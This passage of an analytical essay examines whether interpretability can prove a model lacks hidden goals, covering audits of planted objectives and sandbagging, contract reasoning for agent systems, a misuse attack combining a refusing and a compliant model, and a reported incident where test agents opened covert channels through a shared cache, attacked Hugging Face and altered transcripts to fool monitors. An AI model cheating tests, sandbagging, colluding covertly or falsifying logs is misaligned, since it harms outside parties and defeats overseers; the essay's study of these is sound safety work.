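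*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a further reason not to generalise. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. If training teaches the network which inputs are triggers, then the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, attack and recovery both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

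This helps a defender who has found some triggers. But someone who wants to show that a model has no backdoor has no triggers to learn from, and finding one would refute the claim. The paper points out that Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor.

A buyer who distrusts the supplier could check the training instead of the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the supplier used them in the agreed training procedure. Such a proof takes far more computation than the training alone. The method also works only if the buyer knows which procedure to ask for, and companies often hire a supplier for that knowledge.

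ARC, the group behind heuristic explanations, observes that a lack of structure is generally hard to prove, and this difficulty applies even to networks that nobody has tampered with. The digits of π look evenly distributed, but nobody has proved that they are. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves and passes its result to a later neuron. To guarantee the later neuron's behaviour, researchers would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice they assume that none does until somebody finds one.

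That is a sensible default for curve detectors, but for a deceptive goal it assumes what the company wanted to establish. ARC proposes searching thoroughly for structure before relying on the default, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how good the search is.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how good a search is by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of that data. The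 fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find the objective.

Several later audits replaced the human teams or varied the models. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* gave the same model to AI agents and also tested an agent on ten other planted behaviours. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models, and another had to work out which of them were deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. The largest audit, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 versions of a Llama model.

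| Auditor | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four human teams (Marks and colleagues) | One model with a hidden objective | Three teams found it |
| AI agents (Anthropic) | The same model | 13% of single runs found it, 42% with pooled findings |
| AI agent (Anthropic) | Ten planted behaviours | Found seven |
| One human team (Taylor and colleagues) | Five models, two of them holding back | One classified correctly, then two after the team was allowed to train the models |
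| AI agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 56 models with 14 planted behaviours | Found 35.5% by chatting alone, 58.0% with the best extra tool |

It is unclear how much interpretability contributed. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to its agents' success on the hidden objective. In AuditBench, however, SAEs provided little benefit, and the three best tools all generated varied prompts without access to the model's internals.

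The training method may explain part of the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the target behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues, and others on example conversations. After the less thorough of two kinds of concealment training, tools that read or modify internals raised the average success rate on the document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on the conversation-trained models. After the more thorough kind, the tools lowered the average success rate for both groups. A deceptive goal that arose by itself would have no documents describing it, so the early successes may be a poor guide to finding one.

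One case in AuditBench shows that a list of features can be correct and still not help. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The SAE list included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about coding and never found the cheating.

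### What an unsuccessful search shows

A claim that something exists needs only one example. If an auditor can make the model display the behaviour on demand, that proves the behaviour exists, even if the method used to find it was unreliable. A suspicious feature or an odd transcript is not enough. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' audit, investigators missed one of the two models that were deliberately underperforming and wrongly accused all three that were not.

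An unsuccessful search is only as informative as its detection rate. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit raises no false alarms, the chance that the behaviour is there after the audit finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 10%, AuditBench's best detection rate of 58% lowers the chance to 4.5%, and a rate of 99% would lower it to 0.1%. The chance reaches zero only if d is exactly 1.

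Repeating an audit helps less than you would expect from its average miss rate, because the misses are concentrated in certain behaviours. If AuditBench's agent missed every behaviour at random 64.5% of the time, ten runs would miss only about 1% of them. But using only chat, the agent found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, deference to users in 17 of 64, and, on one type of model, opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16. At that last rate, ten runs would still miss the behaviour about half the time.

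The audits also measure d poorly. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even if the ten behaviours were a random sample of the behaviours that matter. The three successful teams in the study by Marks and colleagues all examined the same model, so their results are little evidence of how well teams would detect other hidden aims. Taylor and colleagues state that they can't estimate a detection rate from one team and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

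Testing more planted models would narrow these ranges, but the rate would still be for planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that these are easier to find, because narrow training leaves readable traces in the activations. Planted behaviours could also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons openly about holding back may be easier to catch than one that just learned to do it. A company can therefore report what share of certain planted behaviours its audit would have caught, but it can't conclude from this that the model has no hidden aim. Training a model against an internal monitor can also teach it to evade that monitor, which makes any detection rate measured beforehand less reliable.

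For some purposes, the company can remove a behaviour without detecting it. Taylor and colleagues restored full performance in every model that was deliberately underperforming by training it on a single correct answer to the kind of question in the test. The same training sometimes improved models that were not underperforming deliberately, so it was an imperfect detector, but this did no harm when the goal was to remove the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial models may be easier to fix than a model with aims of its own.

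### Shorter lists

Proponents of listing features can settle for listing only some of them. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 work focuses on verbalizable representations, the ones a model can put into words. This narrower focus is attractive for safety because an elaborate scheme probably has to pass through states the model can reason about and describe. If so, researchers could leave out the thousands of features for grammar and spelling and still cover much of what worries them.

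Researchers disagree about how well a model can describe its own states. Barez and colleagues review experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations, even without training for the task. But they also cite studies in which models predicted their own settings no better than other models' settings, and in which tools for reading activations gave no advantage over reading the transcript. They conclude that models can access their own states for some tasks, but not reliably.

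A shorter list makes the completeness premise easier to meet but the necessity premise harder. Showing that no describable state concerns deception would not cover habits the model can't describe, or Hubinger's model that has not yet had occasion to think about deception. For the email agent, the contract might still be worthwhile if it plainly claimed only that, on a stated range of inputs, the model had no describable plan to mislead the reader.

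### Absence by design

Some absence claims are easy to prove because they follow from the system's architecture. In an ordinary language model, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the tenth token don't depend on the eleventh. This global invariant about internals holds for every input and every setting of the weights, and proving it doesn't require a probe or a dictionary.

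The company could obtain a more useful guarantee in the same way. Suppose it moves the job of flagging from the email model to a second model that receives only the draft. Signs of a test in the thread can then affect the flag only by changing the draft. If the second model always takes its highest-scoring answer, a given draft gets the same flag whether or not the thread contains such signs. The company has then met a version of the requirement about observation without learning what either model represents. But the draft may also contain signs of a test, and the second model may be bad at recognising records.

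Engineers can also try to remove pathways inside a network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They looked for the parts that perform simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance, and the team could often follow them connection by connection.

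A zero weight removes a connection for every possible input, which is more than an experiment on sampled prompts can show. But it doesn't remove indirect routes. If each neuron receives signals from ten others, a neuron six layers up can still depend on as many as a million. To prove that one part of the network can't influence another, engineers would have to check that no chain of nonzero weights connects them. A computer can do this quickly even for a large network, but in a network trained for general use it will usually find such a chain. To rule one out, developers would have to keep the two parts separate from the start. The circuits that Gao and colleagues found are also specific to particular tasks, so they have the same limits as other circuits.

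Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has. They also reported early results on using sparse models to explain existing ordinary ones. Any absence shown in the sparse model would apply to the ordinary model only as far as the two match, so the problem of the unexplained remainder returns.

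### Nanda's argument and the ambitious case

Neel Nanda, who has worked on interpretability for years and co-wrote the earlier paper on deception detectors, argued in his 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are likely to give high confidence that an advanced model is not deceptive. The tools make errors, and researchers have no good way to measure what the tools miss. He still favours interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, since it may catch some failures that the others miss.

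The ambitious case starts from the weakness of behavioral testing, since a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can pass any number of tests. Only its internals distinguish it from an honest model. Today's dictionaries are only one, fairly young method, so their errors don't show that every method will have them. Nanda's argument doesn't prove that every method will, and neither do the theorems about backdoors, which concern networks that someone has deliberately disguised.

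For existing models, though, the evidence supports Nanda's view. The best dictionaries leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained, their coverage depends on the text that researchers chose, and the most successful tools in the largest audit didn't use the model's internals. The ambitious case looks better for models that developers build with separate pathways from the beginning, but nobody has built a competitive one yet.

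An audit could test the ambitious case more directly than any has so far. One group would plant behaviours in some models, leave others alone, and keep the triggers secret. A second group would try to identify the altered models using a feature list compiled from ordinary text, without seeing the behaviours. If the second group flagged nearly all the altered models and none of the untouched ones, across several training methods, the result would support the completeness premise.

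## Whether a model's contract holds inside an agent system

Even a successful audit of this kind would be evidence only about the model on its own. Suppose the interpretability team establishes the detection and flagging contracts, so the model flags every draft that contains a customer record, as long as the thread is in English and at most 8,000 tokens long. The company then connects the model to a mailbox, a web search tool and a file of notes that the model can read and write, and runs a dozen copies at once. The contract is still true, but it is useful only at the steps where its assumption holds, and the team that established it controls almost none of the conditions it depends on.

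### Who can discharge each assumption

The contract mentions only the thread's language and length. The evidence for it also relied on conditions that the team may never have written down, because its laboratory met them automatically. For a language model, the usual ones are these:

| Assumption | Who can discharge it | How | How it could fail unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights are the ones the team studied | Whoever hosts the model | Compare a digital fingerprint of the weights each time the model loads | The supplier updates the model without changing its name |
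| Every input comes from the stated domain | The engineers who connect the model to its sources of text | Run a filter before every call to the model | The filter checks incoming mail but not search results or notes |
| The context stays within the stated length | The engineers whose software assembles the prompt | Count the tokens just before each call | The software adds instructions or notes after the count |
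| Copies of the model have no unlisted channels between them | Whoever runs the servers | Give each copy its own storage, accounts and network access | Two copies share a service that nobody thought of as a channel |

The context is all the text the model receives in one call. In an agent, it includes instructions, notes and tool results, so a 7,000-token thread can easily be part of a 12,000-token context.

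Nobody in the second column has to understand layer 20. But they do have to know what the interpretability team relied on, and research papers often don't provide that information. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin looked into this for cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and drones whose software controls a physical process. For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), they read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They treat an assumption as the link between a result about a mathematical model and a fact about the deployed machine:

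(the guarantee holds for the model) and (the assumption holds) ⇒ (the guarantee holds for the machine)

They then tagged each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one tag. Of the 637 tags, 53.8% concerned modelling. Two modelling tags covered neural networks, one for their architecture and one for how regularly they behave, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change. Subtracting the other modelling tags leaves about 4% of all tags, or roughly 25, for these two together. Sensing and perception, which networks often handle, accounted for another 8.5%.

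The 4% doesn't measure the share of authors who stated their neural assumptions, because a paper without a network has none to state. Li and colleagues also warn that their broadest tag may include some assumptions about networks, and that page limits may explain some omissions. But they found that papers with networks mostly treated them as generic mathematical functions. When a guarantee that treats a network this way fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible.

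One paper in the survey proves that a controller is safe under the precise assumption that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer can check this assumption with a counter, but not an assumption that the network "perceives the scene well enough", because it doesn't specify anything to count.

### When replies come back

The email agent's outputs affect its later inputs. Customers answer and quote its replies, its search results depend on what it searched for, and it reads its own notes. The model's contract covers only a single call, so to cover a whole run, the company also needs a guarantee that each step leaves the next input inside the contract's domain.

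Engineers prove such things with an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the three requirements:

Init ⇒ Inv

Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′

Inv ⇒ P

Init describes the possible starting states, Next describes one step of the system, and Inv′ is the invariant after that step. P is the safety property the engineer wants. If all three lines hold, P holds at every step, however long the system runs.

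For the email agent, P is "no customer record has left the company". A natural first attempt at Inv is:

the thread is in English and at most 8,000 tokens long, and no customer record has left the company

The third line holds because Inv contains P. The first line holds if the company starts the agent only on suitable threads. That condition is worth stating because Li and colleagues found that many published safety guarantees hold only from particular starting states.

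The second line fails because the existing contracts keep records from leaving during this step but don't keep the next thread in the domain. Suppose a thread starts at 2,000 tokens, and each exchange adds a 300-token reply from the agent and a 500-token answer from the customer. After eight exchanges, the thread is 8,400 tokens long. The customer may also paste in an invoice in French at any time.

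The company could add a program that, before every call, cuts the context to its most recent 8,000 tokens and stops the agent if any of the text is not in English. If the program works, the invariant holds whatever the model and the customer write. However, the agent may lose useful information from the start of a long thread, and some customers will have to wait for a human. Strengthening the model's guarantee so that its replies are always short and in English would help less, because the customer could still write long messages or use another language.

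The filter in front of the mailbox was enough when the model handled one email at a time. It no longer is, because a French search result or an old note would reach the model without passing through the filter.

With this repair, an engineer has a small claim to prove about each part. The trimming program keeps the context short, the language check keeps it in English, and the model and gate keep records from leaving. Dardik and Kang's method generalises this by giving each component an assume-guarantee contract and a local invariant. Together, the local invariants form an inductive invariant for the whole system. They used the method, with some human help, on a protocol from the database company MongoDB that they say is beyond all existing automatic techniques. Their components are conventional programs, whose possible steps an engineer can write out exactly. A language model's next step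 is much harder to describe, so it makes sense for the invariant to depend on the model as little as possible.

In a loop, the exhaustive claim about 20 thread templates would cover only the agent's first reply unless customers also answered by choosing from a form.

### A small chance at every step

No program recognises English perfectly, so the invariant will sometimes fail. Suppose that on each step there is a 0.1% chance that the next input lies outside the domain, independently of earlier steps. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 steps is

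1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For a run of 200 steps, the chance that the contract stops covering the run at some point is about 18%. The chance of a leak is a separate quantity.

To keep the chance of a departure within 1,000 steps below 1%, the chance per step has to be about one in 100,000. To claim this with 95% confidence, the company would need to observe around 300,000 steps without a departure, by the rule of thumb for tests with no failures.

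The calculation holds without independence as long as the chance of leaving is 0.1% at each step, given that the run has stayed inside the domain so far. But that chance probably rises as a conversation gets longer and stranger, so a rate measured on first replies would be too low. A departure can also persist. If the model copies a French sentence into its notes, the sentence will be part of the context for the next customer, and perhaps for many after that.

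### Components that rely on each other

Another difficulty arises if a separate program condenses old notes before the model reads them. The model's contract guarantees that it writes notes in English if the notes it reads are in English, and the program's contract guarantees English summaries if the model's notes are in English. The company wants to conclude that all the notes are in English, but the argument looks circular because each contract assumes what the other guarantees.

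Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) explains when such an argument is valid, using two tiny processes. One repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0.

| What each part guarantees if the other does the same | Does each process meet its contract? | Is it true of the pair? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its variable is always 0 | Yes | Yes |
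| Its variable eventually equals 1 | Yes | No, both stay at 0 forever |

"Always 0" is a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment. If c or d ever changed, either one would change first or both would change at once. A process that changed its variable first would break its guarantee while the other process was still keeping its own, so a process that meets its contract cannot be the first to change its variable.

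To rule out a simultaneous failure as well, the contract has to be stricter than an ordinary implication. Suppose both variables jump to 1 at the same moment. The statement "if d is always 0, then c is always 0" is true of that run, because d is not always 0, and the reverse statement is true for the same reason. This is the permission that Kanno and colleagues pointed out, where each part may fail because the other has. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption:

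if d has been 0 up to step t, then c is 0 up to step t + 1

and likewise with c and d exchanged. Since both start at 0, both are 0 at step 1, therefore at step 2, and so on by induction. Misra and Chandy had used this form of reasoning for networks of communicating processes in 1981.

The notes work the same way. If the file starts empty and each part reads only what the other wrote earlier, the first French note would have to come from a part that had received only English so far, which would break that part's contract. But if someone starts the agent with a French note already in the file, neither part is bound by its contract from then on.

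"Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen at some point. The induction fails because there is no first moment of violation. However long c has been 0, it could still become 1 later. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives examples for AI agents. A rule that one agent may not invest until another has calculated the risk is a safety property, and a rule that every user request eventually gets a response is a liveness property. Two agents that each wait for the other to finish could meet their own contracts and never answer the user.

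Researchers, including Tsay, have since developed rules that allow some liveness assumptions. But *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound rules can't prove every true statement about a pair of components, and the statements they miss are typically liveness properties.

For most agents, a deadline is a simpler solution. "Every customer gets an answer within a day" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment, when the day runs out. With deadlines, the two copying processes no longer meet their contracts. The earlier deadline expires while the other process is still on time, and if the deadlines coincide, neither guarantee lasts the extra step. The engineer therefore finds the problem when checking the parts, before connecting them.

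### Properties that feedback can destroy

This induction relies on finding the first moment at which a single run goes wrong, so it doesn't apply to claims that compare runs, such as the claim that the model's flags don't depend on signs of observation. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, studied noninterference and related claims that "low" users can't learn the secrets of "high" users. One of them, generalised noninterference, requires that whatever a low user sees could have happened with any secret input.

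McLean found that this property survives when two systems run side by side, or when one system's output feeds the other. It can fail when each feeds the other, as in an example by McCullough that McLean analyses. Each of two systems receives secret messages and passes on one message for each one it receives. When someone tells a system to stop, it may stay silent or, if it isn't in the middle of handling a secret message, publicly announce "nothing to cancel". Each system is secure alone, because its announcement could mean that it received no secret messages or that it finished handling them all.

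Now connect the systems so that each passes its secret messages to the other. A message that enters the pair keeps circulating, so one of the systems is always handling it. If each system makes the announcement half the time when it is allowed to, a low user sees these results:

| Announcements | No secret message arrived | A secret message is circulating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither system | 25% | 50% |
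| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

A low user who sees both announcements knows that no secret message arrived. McLean calculated that someone inside the system could use this to send out about a sixth of a bit at a time, even if each system leaks nothing by itself.

Feedback can break generalised noninterference by removing possible runs. The property requires that, for any two runs, there is also a run that combines the secret input of one with the public behaviour of the other. When two systems' outputs have to match each other's inputs at every moment, that combined run may no longer exist. An ordinary safety property can't fail this way, because removing runs never adds a bad one.

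An engineer can avoid the problem by leaving out the feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, prove that noninterference composes without feedback and give a method for preserving it where feedback is necessary. An engineer can also require a stricter property of each component. McLean's strictest property, separability, holds under feedback, but it doesn't allow low events to affect high ones. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found a similar trade-off in software tools. Many of these tools enforce a version of noninterference that ignores what a program reveals by getting stuck, and two programs that satisfy it can form an insecure system when run in parallel. A stricter version that accounts for progress composes well.

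The email agent's notes feed the model's output back into its later calls. Suppose the team shows that signs of a test never affect the model's flag during a single call. The model can still write "this customer may be a tester" in its notes, because the claim covers only the flag. That note is then part of the context for the next thread. If the team classified notes as part of the task, runs with and without the note have different tasks, and the claim allows their flags to differ. If it classified notes as signs of observation, the claim still applies, but the team must have tested it with such notes present. The contract therefore has to specify how notes are classified, which is easy to overlook when the evidence comes from single calls.

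### Safe models in combination

People can also connect models that their developers never intended to work together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether an adversary could get harmful results by combining a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that often complies but lacks the skill to carry them out. The adversary gives the capable model the difficult but innocent part of a task, then has the weaker model make the harmful change. In one experiment with 300 programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded about 43% of the time. Alone, neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time, even when the adversary split the task the same way and gave both parts to one model.

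GPT-4 judged the results, and the models are old by now. Not every weak model was safe to begin with, since one succeeded 24% of the time without help. But the jump from 3% to 43% is too large to attribute to a lenient judge, and the capable model never had to produce anything harmful.

In contract terms, the capable model kept its guarantee throughout. The weak model seemed safe because tests showed that it couldn't do the task, but those tests relied on the unstated assumption that its prompt would not contain an expert's solution to most of the problem. No developer can ensure that this assumption holds for a model that anyone can download.

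Several recent papers state formally that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls an agent safe in isolation if, running alone, it never requests a dangerous program on any input, and proves that two such agents can form an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) needs only three capabilities for its proof. If a forbidden capability requires two others, and two agents have one each, neither agent can reach the forbidden capability alone, but the pair can.

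The second paper goes too far in concluding that no architecture that validates components separately has a formal guarantee of system safety. The theorem shows that "cannot reach the forbidden capability alone" is the wrong guarantee to compose. If one agent's contract instead guaranteed that it never passes on the capability the other agent lacks, and the other agent could not get that capability elsewhere, the system would be safe.

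*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the outputs of groups of language models vary dramatically with the order in which the models speak, and that early judgments spread through a group whether or not they are right. A contract for such a group would have to include the speaking order among its assumptions.

### The isolation assumption in the Hugging Face incident

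In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI intended to keep the agents completely isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

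The channel was a single copy of Artifactory, a package repository from which all the agents installed software. Some agents, mostly ones whose tasks turned out to be impossible, were looking for ways to cheat when they noticed traces of other agents' downloads. They began leaving messages by creating directories in the repository's cache, which required only the permissions they needed to install packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory's makers didn't specifically design it to keep users from communicating.

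Nobody had therefore shown that the assumption of isolation was true. In McLean's terms, isolation is a noninterference claim, because it requires that nothing one agent does changes what another can see. A shared cache violates that claim even if no agent sends a message, because each agent's downloads are visible to the others. Blocking agents from creating directories would have closed the main message board but left this weaker channel open. Giving each agent its own copy of the repository would have removed both, though METR notes that the agents also communicated in other ways.

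The number of agents made discovery much more likely. Suppose each of 10,000 isolated agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the channel. The chance that at least one finds it is again about 63%, because small chances accumulate across parallel agents as they do across sequential steps. Once one agent has left a message, the others no longer have to find the channel independently.

Suppose someone had given OpenAI a sound internal contract for the models, although the evidence in earlier sections suggests nobody could have. If researchers had established the contract on agents working alone, its assumption would have excluded messages from other agents. The contract would have stopped covering an agent once the agent read the message board, so every agent could have joined the attack without breaking its contract. The French email thread had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

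A contract that also covered text from other agents might have been useful. METR describes agents that recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway. If a probe could have reliably detected that recognition in the activations, a gate could have held back an agent's commands whenever it appeared. The contract would have had to guarantee a low miss rate on this kind of input. Even then, the probe would probably have missed the same inputs across many of the hundreds of agents, because they ran on the same few models.

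No contract for a single model would have covered what the group could do. Agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others, and METR concludes that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. The internal contract also would not have shown whether Artifactory isolated its users from one another. Only OpenAI could have established that, because it ran the repository.

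The agents also attacked the records that an outside monitor would rely on. They developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A gate that reads transcripts therefore also assumes that they are accurate, and this has to be shown. A probe may have an advantage here, because it can read from the servers that run the model instead of from logs the agent can reach. But someone would have to check that the agents can't reach those servers either.
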